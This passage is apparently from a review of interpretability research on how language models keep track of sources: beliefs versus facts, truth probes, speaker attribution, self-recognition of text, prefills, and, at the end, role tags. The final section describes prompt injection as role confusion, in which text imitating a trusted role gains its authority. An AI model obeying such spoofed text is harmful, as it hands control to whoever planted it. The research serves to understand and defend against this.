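### Does the model really use these subspaces?

A subspace that DAS finds may pass the swap test without being part of the model's own method. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may transform the network's activations in any way before swapping parts of them. One of their experiments produced a perfect match on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. When any transformation is allowed,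 a perfect swap score would therefore reflect the transformation rather than the model.

Steele and colleagues allowed only linear subspaces, and Sutter and colleagues agree that a linear restriction avoids this triviality. However, the restriction means DAS could miss a mechanism that stores information in some other form. That may be a minor limitation, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a causal variable.

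The other checks compared the subspace with random ones, tested it on new items, and tested whether it also changed answers it had not been fitted to change. There is no obvious reason why a subspace fitted only to change answers about belief would change answers about reality equally well, unless the model uses it for both.

A better check was to remove the router during an ordinary run, with no donor prompt. In OLMo-2-7B, this cut accuracy from 95.6% to zero on questions about belief and from 100% to 2.2% on questions about reality, with answers moving towards the competing colour. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, although its accuracy started at only 60% for belief and 77% for reality. This is strong evidence that the models depend on these directions when they answer normally.

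One check failed on Qwen. Copying a belief router into a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues traced this to donor texts that put the model in a slightly unusual state. The set of sentences was also small and uniform, so they describe the work as a controlled test of a mechanism, not a broad measure of ability.

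### Whose view a truth probe reads

Many researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of detecting when a model lies. If a statement is attributed to someone, though, a probe might pick up either whether it is true or whether it is true according to that person. In the example, "The cup is blue" is false, but it is true according to Anna.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed how easily this can go wrong. They examined contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labelled examples. For each question, it makes one text with each of two opposite answers, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

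$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second pushes the probe to commit to an answer. A probe can satisfy both by tracking Alice's opinion instead of the truth. If it gives the answer Alice agrees with a probability of one and the other answer zero, both terms are zero, however wrong Alice is. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same holds for any yes-or-no property of the questions, although the hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both terms.

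In one experiment, researchers randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to prompts about film reviews. The prompts also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained without labels detected Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Both were present in the activations, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. Probes trained on labelled examples detected the review's sentiment well.

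Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probe may not represent Alice's view. It could instead detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word in the proposed answer. A further experiment avoided this problem by never stating her opinion on the final question. Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered earlier questions wrongly whenever they were about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted that she would do so again, but Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this result on three models.

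Labelled truth probes seem to stay closer to the facts when a model plays a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used probes to score falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "ether". Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers moved these statements only 5% of the way from the average score for false statements to the average for true ones. The direction that separated what a character would accept from what he would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that the model represents endorsement and truth separately. Role-play favoured falsehoods that the character believed over matched ones that he would have rejected, but did not raise their scores to the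 level of true statements.

A conversation can have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B to the model's "yes" and "no" answers. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction would not just follow what the model was about to say. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. Afterwards, factual answers to questions related to that topic scored as non-factual, while scores for answers about basic science barely changed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect.

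The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Sturgeon and colleagues scored separate historical claims, whereas the claims that flipped in Lampinen and colleagues' study were ones the model's side of the conversation had been arguing for. But the studies also used different models and set up the role differently, so we can't tell which difference matters. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives some support to the idea that such probes follow the model's current position. In that study, a probe was fitted after Qwen2.5-7B's first answer, and once the user had spoken again, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept.

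A clear change in a truth score does not necessarily mean a change of viewpoint. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that irrelevant context still had a sizeable effect on a statement's score. A more direct test would apply a truth probe to the sentences about the cup while switching the router between belief and reality. Steele and colleagues note that their reality answers are related to truth directions, but they did not run this test.

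### When the user holds the false belief

Chat models have particular trouble acknowledging a false belief when it is the user's own. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe that…". For third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that…"), the drop was only 1.6%. For older models, the drops were 38.6% in the first person and 15.5% in the third. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks ChatGPT what fraction they believe people use. The model explains that the idea is a myth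 instead of answering "10%".

The small drop for Mary suggests that newer models can usually separate a belief from a fact. But Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that models often answer whether a claim is true when asked whether the user believes it. Ten open-weight models answered prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with different verbs in place of "believe". The right answer is always yes, but when X was false, the models often checked in their written reasoning whether X was true. Answers that followed such a check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

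An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think". An instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2%. Accuracy also varied widely with the phrasing: it was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower for true claims with "I seriously doubt".

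These errors look like a router selecting the fact when the question is about a belief, but nobody has looked for the router in these cases. An important difference from the example of Anna's cup is that the text gives only the user's claim, so the model has to supply the competing fact from its training.

Nguyen and Salim found one internal sign of the problem. In nine of the ten models, the last token of the prompt attended significantly more to a false claim when the model went on to answer wrongly. They then reduced attention to the claim while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on the user's false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell from 83% to 80%. Qwen 3.5 9B barely improved, and the effects in the other eight models were smaller, mixed or absent.

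## Whether beliefs, photographs, fiction and code share one mechanism

A photograph can become outdated, as Sally's belief does. If someone photographs the marble in the basket and Anne then moves it to the box, the picture still shows it in the basket. Psychologists have used such "false photographs" since 1990 to separate reasoning about minds from reasoning about outdated records. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to matched false photographs, maps or signs. The standard interpretation is that people have brain machinery dedicated to reasoning about other minds.

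Language models may not have machinery specific to minds. If they do, the findings about Sally and Anne are little evidence of how they handle a web page or a printed timetable. A general mechanism for any version of events that differs from the present facts would cover both characters and documents.

### Outdated beliefs, photographs and lists

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three matched tasks. In one belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and then its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either watches the move or has already left, and the question is where she would go to find the truck. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before or after the move, and the question is where the picture shows it.

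The third task uses Python code and involves no people or events. A short program stores a list of characters, D, R, 8, G, X, D, under the name `a`. It then creates `b` in one of two ways. The line `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list with the same contents, while `b = a` only gives the original list a second name, an alias. Next, the program changes the R in `a` to an S, and the model has to give the character at that position in `b`. The answer is R for the copy and S for the alias. The copy therefore corresponds to Alice when she misses the move, and the alias to Alice when she sees it.

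Sahin and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. They copied the output of one head at a time, at the last token, from one prompt into another. If $y_t$ is the right answer to the second prompt and $y_c$ is the answer that the patch should produce, the head's score is

$$s = [f'(y_c) - f'(y_t)] - [f(y_c) - f(y_t)].$$

Here $f$ and $f'$ are the logits before and after the patch. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token. Each one-point increase in a token's logit relative to another's multiplies its odds over that other token by about 2.7.

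To find heads that register whether a version is outdated, the researchers paired prompts that differ in this respect but have the same answer. In one prompt, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane unseen, so Alice goes to Elm Avenue. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches, so she again goes to Elm Avenue. A head that carries "her version is outdated" from the first prompt to the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, which is wrong for both prompts. To find heads that carry the answer itself, the researchers used other pairs that swapped the streets but kept Alice's situation the same.

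The heads that detect a divergence between a version and the present facts, concentrated in layers 29 to 35, were mostly different from those that retrieve the answer, concentrated in layers 36 to 46. When both properties changed at once, the new scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the sum of the two sets of scores.

The divergence scores were also similar across tasks, with correlations of 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. If the heads were specialised for stories, we would expect the belief scores to correlate more strongly with the photograph scores than with the Python scores. But most heads had little effect in any task, so a few strong heads can dominate these correlations.

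### Steering beliefs with photographs

A steering experiment gives better evidence. For 22 of the belief-divergence heads, the researchers computed the average difference in output between outdated and up-to-date prompts, separately for each task. They scaled these directions to the same length and added them to the heads' outputs on belief prompts. The photograph directions had the largest effect, moving the model 23.2 logits further towards the other answer than random directions of the same length did. The belief directions moved it 20.9 logits further, and the code directions 15.6. Giving each head another head's direction had almost no effect.

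Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On photograph prompts, the belief-derived directions had 68% of the effect of the photograph-derived ones, and the code-derived directions had 23%. On code prompts, directions from the two kinds of story had 36% and 39% of the effect of the code-derived ones. The researchers chose the 22 heads for their effect on beliefs, which may explain part of the asymmetry. Even so, the tasks probably share a component but not the whole mechanism.

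The stories also contain a confound. The outdated location always comes first, so a head could carry "use the first location" rather than "this version is outdated". Sahin and colleagues used the Python task to separate these possibilities. The divergence heads' outputs grouped programs by whether they made a copy or an alias much more strongly than by any measure of position, and patching those outputs still worked when the two answers were at the same position in the text.

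The signal's effect on the answer is less clear. The researchers added the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts to the residual stream just before the main retrieval heads. Those heads then attended more to the old location than to the current one, and subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. The answers changed much less. Adding the difference made the model choose the old location on 31% of true-belief prompts, and subtracting it made the model choose the current location on only 5% of false-belief prompts. Routes other than this shift in attention must therefore also contribute to the answer.

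As Sahin and colleagues point out, this signal resembles the pointer in a lookback, except that it seems to select "the stored version" or "the current version" rather than a particular person's drink. Each of their tasks has only one outdated version, so they suggest testing Alice's stored value against Bob's to see whether the signal also identifies whose version the model should use. The stories also came from only three templates. In a second model, Gemma 2 27B, the researchers replicated only the head patterns for beliefs and photographs, not the steering.

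### Looking for parts specific to minds

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for mind-specific units directly, using a method from brain imaging. In each of 11 language models, they selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to false-belief stories compared with false-photograph stories. Setting these units to zero did not lower theory-of-mind scores significantly more than zeroing random units or the least responsive ones. Zeroing units selected with arithmetic problems lowered these scores more. These results could mean that the models have no mind-specific units, or that ten stories of each kind were too few to find them.

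*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 new stories per condition. It found units whose removal lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing control units did. But removing the same units had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects as they change. One of the control stories is close to a sourced claim. In it, a transit agency changes a bus's departure time, and the question is what the old printed schedule shows.

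The best evidence for specialisation comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which compared the feed-forward neurons most important for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. These neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain, such as social or physical reasoning, and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Disrupting neurons important for one social task reduced accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on non-social tasks.

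But the social tasks also covered emotions, relationships and norms, and none involved an outdated photograph or document. The neurons could store knowledge about people, such as the fact that someone who loses a competition feels sad, while general attention heads separate the versions of events. Han and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict the divergence heads, but it makes it plausible that a mind-specific step comes earlier, when the model infers what Alice saw.

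### Paintings, dreams and reported speech

Paintings and beliefs, like outdated records, can differ from the facts. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that phrases such as "in the painting" and "Alice believes" all open a mental space, a partial context where an object can have different properties. Formal semantics, which studies meaning with the tools of logic, instead treats beliefs, fiction and tense separately because they permit different inferences.

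Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested which view better describes language models. In a typical text, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and the last sentence mentions the cup again without a colour. They used nine types of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. With Distributed Alignment Search, they found a subspace that controlled which colour the model gave in one type of context, and then used it unchanged in the others. Their transfer index is

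$$T = \frac{c-r}{w-r},$$

where $w$ is the share of answers that the subspace changes in its own type of context, $c$ is the share in another type, and $r$ is the share for a random subspace. An index of 1 means that the subspace works as well elsewhere as where the researchers trained it.

The average index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism, and single runs on Qwen and Falcon3 fell slightly below that. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well.

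A subspace that carried only a colour could also pass this test, since green is the same colour in a painting and in a belief. Steele and colleagues tested this possibility in Qwen models by copying the state from a text about a painting with a different colour. The answer switched to the colour painted in the receiving text, and the other text's colour appeared at most 13% of the time. This is good evidence of a router for paintings, but it supports the claim about transfer between contexts less directly, because the control used only paintings.

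Reported speech is the closest of the nine context types to an ordinary sourced claim, such as a baker telling a customer when the shop opens. In all nine, the colour given for an object was readable at the object's later mention, with 89% to 95% accuracy (chance was 25%). It stayed readable, though less accurately, when the researchers varied the phrasing. Probes for the type of context grouped reported speech with belief. Probe transfer was 0.89 to 0.92 within such groups and 0.53 to 0.76 between them. In a separate test of answers, capable models almost perfectly distinguished what someone "once said" from the competing colour.

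However, the main transfer experiment covered five types of context (possibility, time, belief, fiction and hypotheticals) but not reported speech. There is fairly good evidence that models store and distinguish reported claims, but the idea that the shared router selects them is extrapolated from belief contexts.

Larger models may use a different method from the models in the transfer experiment. In the same researchers' work on belief and reality, models could attribute beliefs only once they reached a size somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The experiment's sentences were also short and mostly about colours, although a probe that distinguished "in the movie" from "in reality" also worked across properties such as wealth and size.

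The transfer tests also measure only which colour a model names. In another experiment, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it chose. A different subspace controlled the choice of person. Changing which claim a model repeats may therefore leave its conclusions unchanged.

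Steele and colleagues propose that contexts that differ from reality share one router, and that reality has a separate one. This would make the shared router consistent with the earlier finding that belief and reality have separate routers. They leave open whether two contexts that differ from reality, such as a belief and a painting, have separate routers when both appear in one text.

Nested contexts give a partial answer. In "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the past belief has to be kept apart from her present one. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models, the two beliefs had separate routers, with no transfer between them. They shared a value slot in Qwen2.5-14B, the only model for which the researchers report this measurement. The researchers found the same pattern for a painting inside a belief. But they trained these routers to tell the two contexts apart, which biases the method towards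 finding differences. If the pattern holds for speech, a model could use it to separate a web page's own claims from those it quotes.

### Separate heads for belief and fact

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that designed and ran experiments on other models. It reported separate attention heads for "personal belief" and "attributed belief". This appears to count against a shared mechanism, but the terms are easy to misread. "Personal belief" here means the model's own factual answer when the text contains someone else's false belief. Both kinds of prompt begin with a statement such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles." An attributed-belief question asks where James thinks the final is held, while a personal-belief question asks where it is really held, which is New Jersey.

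In Pythia-1B, zeroing one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on what James thinks from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on reality stayed at 71%. Zeroing three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 cut accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on what James thinks to 100%. The model chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50%, and scores of 34% and 21% mean that it mostly chose the competing answer.

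Wang and colleagues describe this competition as interference in two directions, in which James's belief can distort the model's answer about reality and the model's knowledge can displace James's belief. In multiple-choice tests of three commercial models, almost all the errors were cases of the model's knowledge displacing the attributed belief. GPT-5.4 was right about reality every time but right about the attributed belief only 49% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 69%. Chat models make the same kind of error about their users' false beliefs.

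These results don't conflict with a general mechanism, because the studies made different comparisons. Sahin and colleagues compared beliefs with other outdated versions, while Wang and colleagues compared beliefs with facts. The same heads could handle beliefs, photographs and copied lists but differ from the heads that supply the present fact. The two sets of heads may also act at different stages, but the studies used different models, so their layers can't be matched.

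The Mechanist prompts also have no photograph or document as a control. James's answer is in the prompt, while the model has to recall the true answer from training, so the layer-4 head might help to copy an answer from the prompt, whatever its source. The heads for reality could suppress copying. They are probably not simple fact-recall heads, since the selection criteria ruled out heads whose removal made the model much worse at ordinary factual questions. Replacing James with a brochure that lists the final in Los Angeles would test whether the layer-4 head is specific to beliefs. If zeroing it also stopped the model from reporting the brochure's answer, it would not be.

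## Telling speakers apart, including the model itself

In a conversation, the sources are the speakers, and the model is often one of them. The experiments on belief mostly involved one or two characters named in the text. A recording of several people may contain no names, so a model that takes audio has to detect from the sound where one speaker stops and another starts.

### Six voices in one recording

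Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, tested three audio language models on recordings of six people each reading aloud for about five seconds. When asked what one of the speakers talked about, the models described the right passage on 6% to 16% of trials. They scored below the 16.7% expected from guessing because some of their descriptions matched none of the six passages.

Das then shifted the attention of some heads by adding a term to the exponent in the attention formula given earlier for lookbacks. The term was $+B$ for tokens in the chosen speaker's segment, $-B$ for tokens in the other five segments, and zero for the rest of the prompt. This edit required no training. When it was applied to 100 heads, under a tenth of the total, the models described the chosen speaker on 90.7% to 99.0% of trials.

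Das picked the heads by asking about each segment in turn and ranking heads by how much of their attention to the audio shifted with the question. A text-only model could also supply the ranking. Developers usually build an audio language model by attaching an audio encoder to an existing text model. Das gave the text models a written version of the task, with six numbered passages, and noted the positions of their top hundred heads. Editing the heads at the same positions in the audio models made those models describe the chosen speaker on 95.0% of trials for Qwen2-Audio, 85.0% for Ultravox and 80.8% for SALMONN. Editing a random hundred heads from similar layers did so on 12.5%, 45.0% and 15.0% of trials.

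A single random set of heads is an unreliable baseline. Das drew ten more for Ultravox, matched layer by layer to the heads ranked on audio, and these random sets scored between 0.7% and 66.3%. The text-derived heads outperformed all ten, so the result for Ultravox still holds.

Ultravox is also the clearest case of inheritance, because its developers left the text model's weights unchanged and the audio model therefore has the same heads. The evidence from Qwen2-Audio is weaker despite the higher score. Its developers trained the language model together with the audio encoder, and no text-only version of that language model exists. Das instead ranked the heads of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a related model with the same arrangement of heads but different weights. The 95.0% score shows that head positions carry over between related models, but not that Qwen2-Audio inherited these heads from its own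 text model.

### Missing information and unused information

A model that names the wrong speaker may lack the information about who said what, or it may have the information and fail to use it. Das's edit shows that the models could report a segment's content once they attended to it enough. But the edit also gives the heads the location of the right segment, which the models had got wrong. And since each person reads only once, a head can succeed by attending to a stretch of the recording, without recognising a voice.

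The way Das chose the heads is better evidence that the model has information it doesn't use. The heads' attention shifted with the question before any edit, and when Das repeated the ranking on other recordings with Ultravox, 94 of the top 100 heads were the same. Part of the model was already tracking the requested segment, though apparently too weakly to control the answer. The edit is much cruder than this natural shift. With $B = 5$, it multiplies the chosen segment's attention weight relative to the other speakers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. On Ultravox, only 17% of the attention that the segment gained came from the other speakers. The rest came from the prompt's text and the first token, where models tend to put unused attention. The experiment therefore shows what these heads can be made to do, but they may behave differently in ordinary use.

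A training experiment supports the same conclusion. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 20 speech models on real conversations and found that many relied on what a speaker would plausibly say and ignored the voice. They showed this by using voice cloning to give one sentence to a different speaker, which changed the right answer but not the transcript. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-Omni, on about 60,000 questions that included such swaps, and it improved strongly. They kept the audio encoder fixed during training, so its output must already have contained usable information about the voices.

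At least one model mostly avoids this failure. When given a sentence and asked which of five voices had said it, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 94.1% of the time, while the best open model was right 45.0% of the time.

### Who said what in written conversations

Transcripts normally label each speaker, so a model does not need to recognise voices, but it still has to keep each claim attached to its label. This is hard to test on ordinary transcripts because the wording reveals so much about who is speaking. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) found that language models, without audio or video, were better than people at predicting who would speak next in a meeting.

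Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026), in *Voices as Handles*, designed a test that blocks most of these cues. Several people talk separately to the same assistant, and the researchers interleave the conversations into one history. One person mentions pottery and cooking, others mention different hobbies, and later someone asks, "What hobbies did I practice?" Only the speaker labels show whose hobbies are whose. Qwen3.5-9B answered 71.9% of questions correctly when the labels were correct and 24.2% when there were none. When the researchers moved the labels on the relevant turns to other people, the model gave the original answer only 3.0% of the time. The wording of the claims didn't change, so the labels must have determined whose claims the model reported.

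Speaker labels can also be vectors instead of words. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to turn a voice recording into four vectors, which they put before each turn in place of a name. They left the language model unchanged, and it answered 70.4% of questions correctly. Each turn used a different recording, so the model had to recognize similar but not identical vectors as the same speaker.

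In long-running group chats, the speaker's label may be lost before the model reads the claim, and source tracking inside the model cannot then recover it. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems, which extract facts from past messages and store them for later. Many of these systems resolve a conflict by overwriting the older entry. That makes sense if one user has changed their mind, but if two users disagree, it deletes one person's claim. The best system was right 46.0% of the time, and a plain keyword search scored 43.2%, more than most of the specialised systems. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a baseline system had failed.

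### The present speaker and the other speaker

None of these text studies looked inside the model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a related property, the emotion each speaker expresses. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly assigned emotion for each speaker, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then looked for directions in the activations that represented each speaker's emotion during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns.

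The directions depended on whose turn it was. The human's emotion during the human's turn had nearly the same direction as the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The emotion of whoever was *not* speaking had a different, almost perpendicular direction. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". So Claude appears to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, with no special direction for the user or for itself.

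This records a source in relative terms, like the ordering IDs in the lookback experiments. The encoding also changes at every turn. If the user is sad, the model represents that sadness along one direction while the user speaks and along another while Claude replies. The dialogues had only two speakers, so we can't tell from them how the model would separate two "others" in a group. The "other speaker" directions also seem to include how the present speaker might react, not just the other speaker's state.

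Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotion. A probe did well on held-out examples of its training scenarios, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that any lasting record is probably either non-linear or stored where attention can retrieve it when needed. Another of their results fits the retrieval explanation. In sentences about a calm friend and an upset one, a later "her" carried little emotion in the early layers, but the emotion of the friend it referred to appeared in the later layers.

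A model can also lose track of which side of a conversation it is on. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate with and advise one another. The agents sometimes dropped their assigned role and mirrored their partner. This happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject, and mostly after seven or more turns. The agents may have kept a weak record of who was who, or they may have stopped following their instructions.

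### Remembering which words were its own

Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a human test of this ability for six open models, four of them versions of Gemma 3. The user either gives both words of a pair or gives the first and has the model supply the second. The model then says whether the second word came from the user or from itself.

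When this question came straight after each pair, every model was right about its own words 100% of the time. That score proves little, because the model's word was still in the input, next to a prompt that lacked it. The model could therefore work out the answer without any record of having produced the word. A model that attributed every word to itself would also have scored 100%. Gemma 3 12B tended to do this in one version of the test, where it was right about only 47.9% of the user's words. Llama 3.3 70B did not, and was right about at least 94% of them.

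In a second experiment, the models went through all the pairs before answering any questions about sources. Accuracy on their own words fell to 47.6%, while accuracy on the user's words was 66.4%. The average, 57%, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the gap reflects a tendency to answer "the user". One version of Gemma 3 27B, tested without feedback, got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs.

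The models probably still had the information about the source, if the earlier turns were still in the input, as the set-up implies. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right, Gemma 3 12B began to systematically give the opposite of the correct answer. A model with no information about the source could not be wrong so consistently.

### Words placed in the model's mouth

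Software that runs a chat model can also write part of the model's reply for it, which developers call a prefill. Role tags can't reveal a prefill because it is inside the assistant's turn, so the model needs some other sign that the words aren't its own. Role tags do matter when a model mistakes outside text for its own reasoning.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) investigated what that sign might be. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial, but added a direction for "bread" to the model's activations at the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then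 often said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason for it.

In one control, adding the direction for another random word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the activations is not enough to produce it. In a second control, adding the "bread" direction after the reply, at the question about intent, did not have the effect either. The model's answer therefore depends partly on activations from before the word appeared. The effect was largest when the direction was added slightly over halfway through the layers, and it was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

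Claude may remember what it intended, or it may work out afresh, from the altered activations at the sentence, which word it would have said. Lindsey accepts a range of possibilities between these two. In either case, Claude seems to judge authorship by whether the word fits what came before, much as people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. A label recording who wrote the word would not have changed when Lindsey altered those activations.

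In a related test, researchers ask a model whether someone has injected a concept into its activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably name the concept.

### Recognising its own writing

A model may also recognise text it wrote in a conversation no longer in its input. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes this as identifying the author from statistical regularities in the text, since the model has no memory of writing it. Good performance would show that a model can recognise its own style, but not that it keeps a record of who wrote what.

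Results are mixed on whether models can recognize their own writing. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that the chat model could tell its own text from human text in three of four datasets, while the base model could not. It also found a direction in the residual stream for claiming authorship. At the best settings, adding the direction made the model claim it had written every text, including those written by people, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. The direction clearly controls what the model says about authorship, but it could act at a late step towards the answer rather than in the recognition itself. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on one another's writing and concluded that they are incapable of self-recognition, though telling one model from nine others is harder than telling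 a model from a person.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied style and intention together. They took trivial preferences that a model held consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the opposite into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. When asked whether all of the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged untouched text. With more explicit prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

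Opus 4.5 also often went back to its usual preference without flagging anything, and sometimes flagged the inserted reasoning but went along with it. Claude models were much more likely to flag the reasoning when another model had rephrased it, but rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they went back to their own preference. That depended mainly on whether the reasoning argued against the preference. So a model may act as if a claim isn't its own without being able to say so, and a researcher who only asks about authorship would miss this.

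Some apparent self-recognition relied on incidental cues. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags substantially changed how often Opus 4.5 said the text wasn't its own. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. A cleaner comparison showed 14 models the same conversations with some replies replaced. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, separated original from replaced replies with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on replaced replies, and they did so rarely.

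## Whether role tags determine who a model takes to be speaking

Although role tags can't reveal a prefill, they reliably show the source of most other text. Only the chat software can insert the special tokens that mark role boundaries. If a web page contains characters that look like a role tag, the software converts them into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the role of any stretch of text by finding the last special token before it and reading the role name that follows. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that a transformer with only two layers can carry out this rule.

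Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models don't reliably follow role tags. They argue that models infer who is speaking from cues such as style, word choice and position, and follow these cues over the tags when the two conflict. A model then internally treats text as belonging to a role other than the one its tags give it, which they call role confusion. Text that imitates a trusted role can therefore gain that role's authority, which they consider the cause of prompt injection.

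### How a role probe works

Ordinary chats would be bad training data for a probe meant to detect tags, because text under each tag tends to have its own style. User messages tend to be questions and requests, while reasoning sounds like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on chats could therefore learn to detect style instead of tags, so if it later responded to style, this would reveal nothing about the model.

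Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the text the same and changing only the tags.

1. They took 250 passages of about 1,000 tokens from collections of general web text, such as an advertisement for a barbecue class.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put them in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags.
3. They ran the model on all 1,250 copies and saved the residual stream at every token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
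4. For each layer they studied, they trained a linear classifier to predict which tags surrounded a token.

If $h$ is the residual stream at a token, the classifier gives each role $r$ the probability

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})},$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights and constant it has learned for that role. The probability of "user" is the token's Userness. Toolness, Systemness and Assistantness work the same way, and the score for reasoning is CoTness, after "chain of thought". Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from a middle layer.

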